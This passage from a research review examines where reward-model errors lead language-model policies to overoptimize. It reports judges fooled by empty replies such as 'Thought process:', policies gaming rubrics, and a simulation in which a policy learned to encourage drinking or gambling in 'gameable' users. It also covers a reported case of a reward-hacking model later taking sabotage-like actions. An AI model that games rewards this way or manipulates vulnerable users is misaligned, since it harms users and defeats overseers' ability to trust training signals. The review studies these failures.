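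*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect by removing the division by the standard deviation. This improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, but made little difference with noise-free sparse rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to the same problem, in which tiny score differences within a group of nearly identical images become large advantages.

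This can also happen when developers add a small bonus to the main reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines AI agents that receive such a bonus at each step. When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same main reward, and the bonus may be the only difference between their rewards. Its weight then cancels out in the division, so shrinking the bonus doesn't reduce its influence.

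### Errors with extreme scores

So far the error has had a fixed size, but real errors vary, and a few may be enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can protect against these enormous errors. That depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

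Suppose that scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, and a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average score by about 15 points, at a distance of only 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A policy that instead raises the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 gains about the same amount at a distance of only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at that smaller distance could gain at most about 0.02 points.

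Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If the extreme scores are errors, such a policy is no better than the reference policy. If error and gold reward are both light-tailed and independent, and gold reward has no upper limit, then sufficiently weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference policy can raise gold reward to any level.

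To see which case applies, they scored sequences with two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores were light-tailed, while a smaller reward model's scores again looked light-tailed.

A search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference policy and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might still find a sequence that is easier to exploit.

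A local reward error can do harm even when it is light-tailed. The invented references in the first table reached 96% of the output with an error of only 1 point. The reassuring theorem about light tails requires the error to be independent of quality, and a local error usually isn't. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only responses of middling quality have noisy scores. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero, but almost every response that scores above a very high threshold is a middling one whose score was raised by noise. They suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

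Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also described common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to create them, by raising the size of every proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves every ranking unchanged, so it would have no effect on ranking accuracy or on best-of-n. But when they trained a policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, gold reward first rose and then collapsed. Using a different penalty, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse.

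In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find token sequences that a reward model scored too highly. Under the KL penalty, the policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, while an independent reward model's scores for the same outputs rose and then fell. The setup was artificial because the reward model received only the response, without the prompt. Still, the result suggests that light-tailed scores under the reference policy don't guarantee that scores will stay light-tailed during training.

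The KL penalty can still help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary proxy reward model, a policy trained with the penalty did much better than one trained without it.

### When a rare error takes over

The conflicting results mostly describe different stages of training. Rarity matters a great deal at the beginning, which Shang and colleagues' proposition covers, but little at the endpoint, which the KL formula gives. Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training would have to sample a response with probability 10⁻¹⁸ before it could find a policy that relies on one.

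In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a rewarded response can be before training misses it. They rewarded several models for producing a specific film quotation. They tested an all-or-nothing reward and one that gave partial credit for similar text.

| Model | Before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
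|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | more than 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The quotation was a deliberate target, but a training algorithm treats an overrated bad response in the same way. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen2-7B improved little for about 40 steps and then rapidly, much like the two-response example. The results don't establish a general threshold. On a competition math problem, another model started with a 3.9% success rate, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B's, but reached only 10% with an all-or-nothing reward. With partial credit for correct steps, it reached 92%.

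A learned reward model gives every response a number, so it can give partial credit to responses that come close to exploiting an error. If it scores an answer with one dubious reference slightly above an answer with none, and an answer with two slightly above that, training can gradually lead the policy to a long list of invented references that it would never have produced at the start. The policy is much more likely to miss an error if no rise in score leads toward it.

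A reward that rises gradually can also leave a policy stuck partway. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two constraints, such as a rule about how the response must begin. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach it both. If a reward model gives partial credit to a bad kind of answer, the policy could therefore discover that kind of answer sooner or take longer to reach the worst version of it.

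Reinforcement learning is also more likely to exploit a reward error that affects many prompts. In a run of 800,000 draws, a style with a probability of one in 100,000 on every prompt appears about eight times. If the style scores well only on the 80 Welsh answers, it will almost certainly not appear in any of them. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, an update that reinforces the style on one prompt can also make it more likely on others.

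*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a policy reasons about how to get reward instead of just doing the task. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more varied the training tasks must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Although simplified, the model suggests that a small reward error shared by many kinds of prompt could be more dangerous than a large one confined to a single kind.

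## Where has reward overoptimization been found to concentrate?

Studies usually report the drop in gold reward as an average, which doesn't show which prompts or responses account for it. Several studies have traced the drop to unusual responses or to responses with very high scores. There is less evidence about which kinds of prompt are most affected.

### Curves that average over prompts

Gao and colleagues established the usual way to measure overoptimization. With a large reward model as the gold standard, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

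best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d)

Gold reward starts at 0. The constant a determines how fast it rises at first, and b determines how soon it turns down. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

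They suspect that gold reward falls mainly because of responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, since independent, normally distributed errors would not be enough to cause the fall. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, while the optimized policy writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. But the curves can't show which prompts the fall happens on, because each point is an average over prompts.

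The average gold reward can fit the best-of-n formula well even when prompts behave differently. Suppose that every prompt follows the formula with a = 1, but b is 0.2 for nine prompts in ten and 0.8 for the rest. The average then follows the formula exactly with b = 0.26, just as it would if b were 0.26 for every prompt. It peaks at about 110 draws, where the average gain is 0.96 points. Gold reward on the prompts with b = 0.8 peaks at around three draws, and by 110 draws it is about 1 point below where it started.

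### Empty answers that a judge accepts

When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that their judge accepted responses containing only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", as correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they describe using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether a policy's responses to reasoning problems matched reference answers. The policy learned to write only these openings, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply.

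The researchers then gave a range of judges ten replies that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and several opening phrases. Every acceptance was therefore a false positive. The table shows the average false positive rate over the ten replies.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
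| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Multi-sub RM 7B | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These judges are now old, so the rates are only weak evidence about current models. But they show that a judge can fail in this way and still score well on ordinary measures of accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B was 94.3% accurate on a public benchmark for judges and agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did.

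Some of the errors depended heavily on the exact reply or the dataset. On AIME, a set of olympiad-level math problems, a specialized judge called General-Verifier accepted the reply "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time but "Solution" only 0.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but on none of the mixed-subject questions. A developer who tested one empty reply on one dataset could easily have concluded that either judge was safe.

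A low false positive rate can still be dangerous on hard problems, because an empty reply only has to earn more reward than a real attempt. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 15.3% of AIME problems. If a policy solved 10% of those problems and GPT-4o graded its real attempts correctly, the policy would earn more reward by writing only that sentence. A policy may also find this exploit easily, because solutions often begin with such phrases and it only has to learn to stop early.

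To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on them all. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, accepted the empty replies 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on those examples alone, had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples helped more with the worst combination of reply and dataset, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

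The test replies were not among the added examples, so the repair generalized to some extent. But a policy in training can try many more than ten phrases. The researchers found further exploits by searching for phrases similar to the known ones, and one of them, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

### When a policy misses the error

A judge can have a large error that the policy never exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a judge to see which ones a 4-billion-parameter policy would exploit. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. The bonus was large, since an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as a success. They tested each feature in one run on instruction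 following and another on health questions.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned to add blessings to answers about health but not to answers in the instruction-following run, and the reverse was true of the format bonus. A reward error of the same size can therefore be exploited in one domain and have no visible effect in another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature in the other two runs, and that longer training might have changed the result.

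The policy found a feature sooner if the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The Price equation predicts this for traits that accompany a high score, although there were only six runs. A feature found late could still cause substantial damage. In the instruction-following runs, the policy took longest to exploit self-praise, but its score on a separate instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7 after. Training without a bonus raised the score to 33.3.

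### Errors at the top of the ranking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. They rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt from 0 to 1 by gold reward and assume that the proxy puts the same responses in a different order. If u is a response's proxy rank and g(u) is its gold rank, the ideal policy under a KL penalty has an average gold rank of

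∫ g(u) × e^(u/β) du / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to high proxy ranks. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the proxy's ranking gets 63% of the policy's probability, and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%. The KL divergence depends only on β, so proxies with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the reference policy.

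Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it misranks most of the others. They say the main problem is telling excellent responses from great ones. But their formula shows that confusing the two does limited damage. If the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, even unlimited optimization produces a response better than 90% of what the reference policy writes. A much smaller group of terrible responses does more harm if the proxy ranks them first.

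| β | KL divergence | Gold rank with a correct proxy | Best 10% in reverse order | Worst 1% ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 nats | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 nats | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 nats | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 nats | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

Both faulty proxies are wrong at the top of their rankings, but they differ in how bad their top-ranked responses are. The formula describes only the end of ideal training, so it doesn't account for the time a policy needs to find a rare response.

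Zhang and colleagues tested their idea with rubrics written by GPT-4.1. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric, then compared two strong answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In the longer versions, it repeated this with the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ("good"), Gemini 2.5 Pro ("great") or several leading models ("diverse"). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare each resulting policy with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

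They also measured how often each set of rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. They used pairs from Qwen3-8B for the high-reward region and pairs from the untrained policy for the low-reward region. Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than chance.

| Answers used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Policy's win rate, health | Policy's win rate, finance |
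|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Both win rates and professional benchmark scores fell, in health and in finance. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

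The table supports the theory only moderately. Across the five sets of rubrics, the health win rate correlates at 0.92 with accuracy on high-reward pairs and at 0.85 with accuracy on low-reward pairs, so the two accuracies are hard to separate. Comparing one good pair with one great pair is more informative. The great pair produced higher accuracy on high-reward responses and lower accuracy on low-reward ones, and its policy won more often in every domain tested. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which could inflate the win rates, but the great pair also had higher benchmark scores in health and finance.

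Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found reward hacking among top-scoring responses, in a larger training project at ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they report adding five million prompts to a set of one million and getting no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, their reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference that was supposed to be correct or the best of several. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores, so a developer could check the highest-scoring outputs first.

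### Differences between domains

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, plotted gold reward separately for medicine and science. They trained one 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and another on science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on other benchmarks in its field and used Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades as a stand-in for gold reward.

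| Field | Highest gold score | Step of the peak | Gold score at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | about 240 | about 28% |
| Science | 67.5% | about 200 | about 46% |

In medicine, the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%, while the gold score fell. The judge often erred by marking a criterion as met when Claude marked it as missed, but it rarely made the opposite error.

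Yang and colleagues also divided the criteria by type. For comparison, they trained policies with a random part of each rubric left out at every step, which reduced reward hacking. At step 600, the ordinary medical policy met 31.3% of the context-awareness criteria, while a policy trained with about half of each rubric left out met 44.0%. The two scored almost the same on communication, at 35.4% and 35.9%. In science, the ordinary policy was 14 points behind on criteria requiring comparisons but only 4 points behind on those requiring examples.

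This suggests that quality fell most where an answer needed specific content. Late in training, the ordinary policies filled their answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, which could satisfy criteria about structure on any prompt. But the breakdown compares different policies at the same step, so it doesn't directly show what one policy lost after its peak. Every science answer the ordinary policy gave late in training also reached the length limit, and some may have been cut off before the required content.

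A policy can also get worse in ways that no rubric criterion covers, and measuring how accurately a judge applies the rubric would not detect this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from errors by the judge. They found that stronger judges reduced hacking, but judges without a rubric could still prefer the original model to the trained one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that they preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts even when the training judge was strong.

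*Rubric Dropout* trained each policy in one field. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance trained a single policy on many kinds of task, which is closer to the situation where a reward error limited to one kind of task might go unnoticed. Overall performance peaked at about step 3,500. Scores for creative writing and instruction following rose and then fell, while scores for code, which a program could test, kept improving. The math result is unclear because the paper describes math both as a task that declined and as one that steadily improved.

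When a reward error affects every prompt, overoptimization may not concentrate in any particular domain. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a policy on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, a drop too large to come from only a few tasks. The policy usually filled its 256-token limit before reaching the line where it was supposed to answer.

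### Are some prompts especially vulnerable?

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared policies' responses to each of 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, giving 1,920 comparisons across 12 training settings. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A comparison counted as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while the score from a Claude judge fell.

In one example, someone asked about tax software. The policy first recommended TurboTax and H&R Block, but at a later checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose slightly, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10 and another's fell from 7 to 4.

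Under the most aggressive version of PPO, 37 of 256 comparisons (14.5%) met the definition of hacking. In three of the 12 settings, individual prompts showed hacking, with the two scores moving apart, even though the averages at successive checkpoints never showed it.

Abahana also concludes that hacking is localized to particular prompts, because 38 of the 64 prompts showed it two or more times. That count doesn't support the conclusion, because about 39 prompts would have done so if the 127 cases of hacking had fallen on prompts at random, with each setting keeping its own rate.

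Some of the cases may also be noise. The definition counted even tiny changes, and each judge scored a response only once. Under aggressive PPO, the proxy and judge scores both rose in 26 comparisons and both fell in 27. The proxy score rose while the judge's fell in 37, and the reverse happened in 30. If the two scores had moved independently, each with an even chance of rising or falling, all four counts would be around 30, and the differences from that are small enough to be chance. The tax example shows that real failures occurred, but the study doesn't establish that some prompts are more vulnerable than others. Scoring each response several times would help separate real changes from noise.

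### Does low accuracy in a domain predict a loss there?

In best-of-n sampling, overoptimization is linked fairly directly to the domains where the reward model fails. The InternLM2-7B reward model scored below chance on code in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, and Gui and colleagues found that using it to choose programs gave worse results than picking one at random.

None of the studies described here directly links a reward model's accuracy in one subdomain to a loss of gold reward there under reinforcement learning. *Chasing the Tail* comes close, but it measures accuracy in a region of responses and reports the policy's overall win rate. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with loss of gold reward within prompt categories and found only weak to moderate correlations under PPO, but none of their reward models had a severe error confined to one category.

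The comparison between medicine and science is also evidence against a simple link between a judge's error rate and the loss in gold score. Late in training, Yang and colleagues' judge wrongly credited about 40% of the criteria in medicine and 37% in science, yet the gold score had fallen by about 3 points in medicine and more than 21 in science. *Checking the Checkers* reports that another weak judge had false positive rates of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, which would fit the larger loss in science. But those rates come from a different experiment, and two fields are too few to establish a relationship.

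A reward model's accuracy can also change as the policy learns. The same review reports that, with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. Accuracy measured before training could therefore make a domain look much safer than it later becomes. To properly test the connection between reward model accuracy and overoptimization, researchers would need to train one policy on several domains and repeatedly measure the gold reward and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses in each domain.

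## Does the learned behavior stay in the subdomain where the reward was wrong?

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior it learns in one subdomain could show up in all the others. But in a 2024 simulation, a policy learned to give harmful advice to 2% of its users and treated the rest normally. At OpenAI, a behavior rewarded under one personality setting also became more common in conversations without that setting.

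### Harmful advice for 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training a policy on its own users' ratings. In the paper's therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or an urge to steal, and the policy replies once. The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another copy of that model simulated the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.

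The researchers trained the policy with an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts instead of paired comparisons. In each round, the current policy produced a new batch of conversations. The researchers then updated it on the best-rated sixteenth, labeled thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, labeled thumbs down.

Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The trained policy encouraged the harmful behavior in gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. This is a reward error on rare prompts, and the result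 fits the earlier point that a prompt's frequency doesn't change which answers to it are ideal.

In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed how the policy could recognize them.

| Difference between gameable and other users | Result |
|---|---|
| Favorite color (red or blue) in the profile | The policy learned the harmful behavior faster than with the "gullible" profiles |
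| Subtle differences in the opening message, no profile | The policy struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two |
| No difference until the user's second message | Harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

The cue could therefore be arbitrary, but when it was weak, the harmful behavior spread to other users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the policy more careful at first.

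Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored the same as the original model.

The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed general safety data into every round, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In another setting, where the booking tool always failed, the filter stopped the policy from claiming it had booked a ticket, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

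The users were simulated, and the researchers instructed the gameable ones to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Real users also don't come with a profile that states the relevant trait, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have something similar.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

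OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less harmful habit that did spread. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful, enthusiastic answers. OpenAI used a dedicated reward to train its models to follow this prompt. It later audited the reward and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

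The first sign came in November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, when OpenAI checked ChatGPT's verbal habits and found the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before. The increase didn't seem alarming, but Gizmodo reported that by March some users were complaining about goblins in "almost every conversation."

OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. The remaining third of mentions came from conversations that didn't use the personality.

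OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, to see whether the habit was spreading. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Suppose goblins initially appear in one of every 100 Nerdy answers and one of every 7,800 others. A tenfold increase in both takes them to one in 10 and one in 780. The habit remains concentrated in Nerdy answers but also becomes more common in the others.

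The behavior also spread through reused data. Developers often fine-tune new models on answers written by earlier ones. If those answers contain a verbal habit, the new model learns it as part of ordinary good writing, even without the original reward. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

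OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

This is OpenAI's account of its own investigation, and it doesn't include an experiment that retrained a model without the faulty reward. It is good evidence that the habit spread from one setting to others, but it doesn't show how much of the later growth came from reinforcement learning and how much from reused data.

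### A possible explanation

Neither study tests why one behavior stayed confined and the other spread. One explanation, inferred from the two cases, is that a behavior stays local if the prompt carries a recognizable cue and the reward penalizes the behavior when the cue is absent. The behavior would spread if it had no effect on the reward outside the faulty subdomain.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose that a policy starts with the same probability of some habit on every prompt, and that training can change two parameters. One, g, raises the log-odds of the habit on all prompts. The other, c, raises them only when the cue is present:

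log-odds without the cue = starting value + g

log-odds with the cue = starting value + g + c

When the policy shows the habit on a prompt with the cue and earns a high reward, the update raises g and c equally. If the reward on other prompts does not depend on the habit, nothing lowers g again, and half of the increase in log-odds carries over to prompts without the cue.

| Frequency with the cue | Frequency without the cue |
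|---|---|
| 0.1% (start) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 24% |

These figures are the same whether the cue appears in 2% of prompts or in half of them. A rarer cue only makes training take longer. OpenAI's result was more extreme than the toy model's, because nearly equal proportional increases would mean that almost all the change was in g.

If the reward penalizes the habit on prompts without the cue, each time the habit appears on them g falls and c does not change. The policy can then keep the habit where it is rewarded and lose it elsewhere, but the penalty can also eliminate the habit everywhere. If 2% of prompts contain the cue and the rewards and penalties are equally large, g at first falls 48 times as fast as c rises. The habit will end up confined to prompts with the cue only if the policy responds strongly to the cue or already shows the habit mostly when the cue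 is present. When half of the prompts contain the cue, as in the favorite-color experiment, the effects of the rewards and penalties on g initially cancel, and c can grow right away.

The explanation fits the therapy experiment, where most users gave bad advice low ratings. It also fits Williams and colleagues' further finding that harmful behavior often carried over to settings the policy had not trained on, where no user had penalized it. It is less clear whether it fits the goblin case. The habit spread even though the Nerdy prompt was a perfect cue, so a cue alone wasn't enough to confine it. OpenAI describes a single goblin as harmless or even charming, which suggests that its other rewards may not have penalized one much, but it doesn't report how those rewards scored creature words.

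### Does a penalty elsewhere confine a behavior?

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, directly tested the effect of penalties on other prompts. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, a faulty checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors per problem fixed.

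Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, though results varied widely between runs. The contrast was clearer with GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by about 66 with a shared one. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

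Li and colleagues explain this by how training on one problem affects the others. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer less likely there and, through shared parameters, on other problems too. The strength of this effect depends on how often the network gives the answer on problems where the checker rejects it. In one variant, the network initially gave the wrong answer about equally often on all problems, and training suppressed it even when the checker accepted it on half of them.

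A penalty can hold back a behavior only if the policy sometimes shows that behavior where the penalty applies. For example, a large penalty for mentioning goblins in legal advice would have no effect on a policy that never mentions them there during training.

In the multiplication task, training suppressed the rare wrong answers even on the problems where they were rewarded, whereas the therapy policy kept its harmful behavior for gameable users. The rewards could explain this difference. A correct multiplication answer earned as much as a rewarded wrong one, so switching to the correct answer did not lower the network's reward, but gameable users rated harmful encouragement above good advice.

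The multiplication experiment has important limits besides its size. With the Adam optimizer, the two largest learning rates amplified even the wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one problem. The checker also penalized each wrong answer on every problem where it didn't accept it, so the experiment didn't test a reward that is neutral on those problems.

Fine-tuning experiments on larger models also support the idea that training on other prompts can confine a behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built on the known result that GPT-4o fine-tuned only on programs with security flaws also gives malicious or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. They mixed the flawed programs with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested the resulting models on general questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to format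 its answer as a piece of Python text.

| Share of flawed programs in the data | Bad answers, ordinary questions | Bad answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Even when ordinary conversations made up only 10% of the data, they almost eliminated bad answers to general questions. But the bad answers returned when a cue resembled the flawed programs. Ordinary conversations train the model to behave differently when the cue is absent, although they don't penalize bad behavior as a reward would.

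*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an apparently similar case from reinforcement learning at Anthropic. A model learned to exploit faulty rewards in coding tasks, and later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage. Dubiński and colleagues report that further training on human preferences left such a model misaligned only in some contexts. That training may have corrected the behavior only in the kinds of conversation it covered.

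### Does an indifferent reward let it spread?

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that feedback from one user, or a few, can change a model's answers for everyone. In their simulation, malicious users got a 7-billion-parameter model to produce a false claim some of the time and gave it a positive rating whenever it did. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback, trained the model on all of it with KTO, and then asked the model plain questions that any user might ask about the subject of the false claim.

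With 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Adding more ordinary feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal" to the false claim, so it doesn't cancel the claim's effect.

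The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. At similar amounts of malicious feedback, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. But a preference for insecure code carried over, appearing in 60% of the programs it wrote. The false claims spread only to other people's questions on the same subject, whereas goblins turned up in unrelated conversations.

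In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one of 24 model traits at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the others changed. They used prompting, fine-tuning or GRPO, with a GRPO reward that scored only the chosen trait. Across all the methods, the other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the chosen one. For example, fine-tuning a model to cooperate made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

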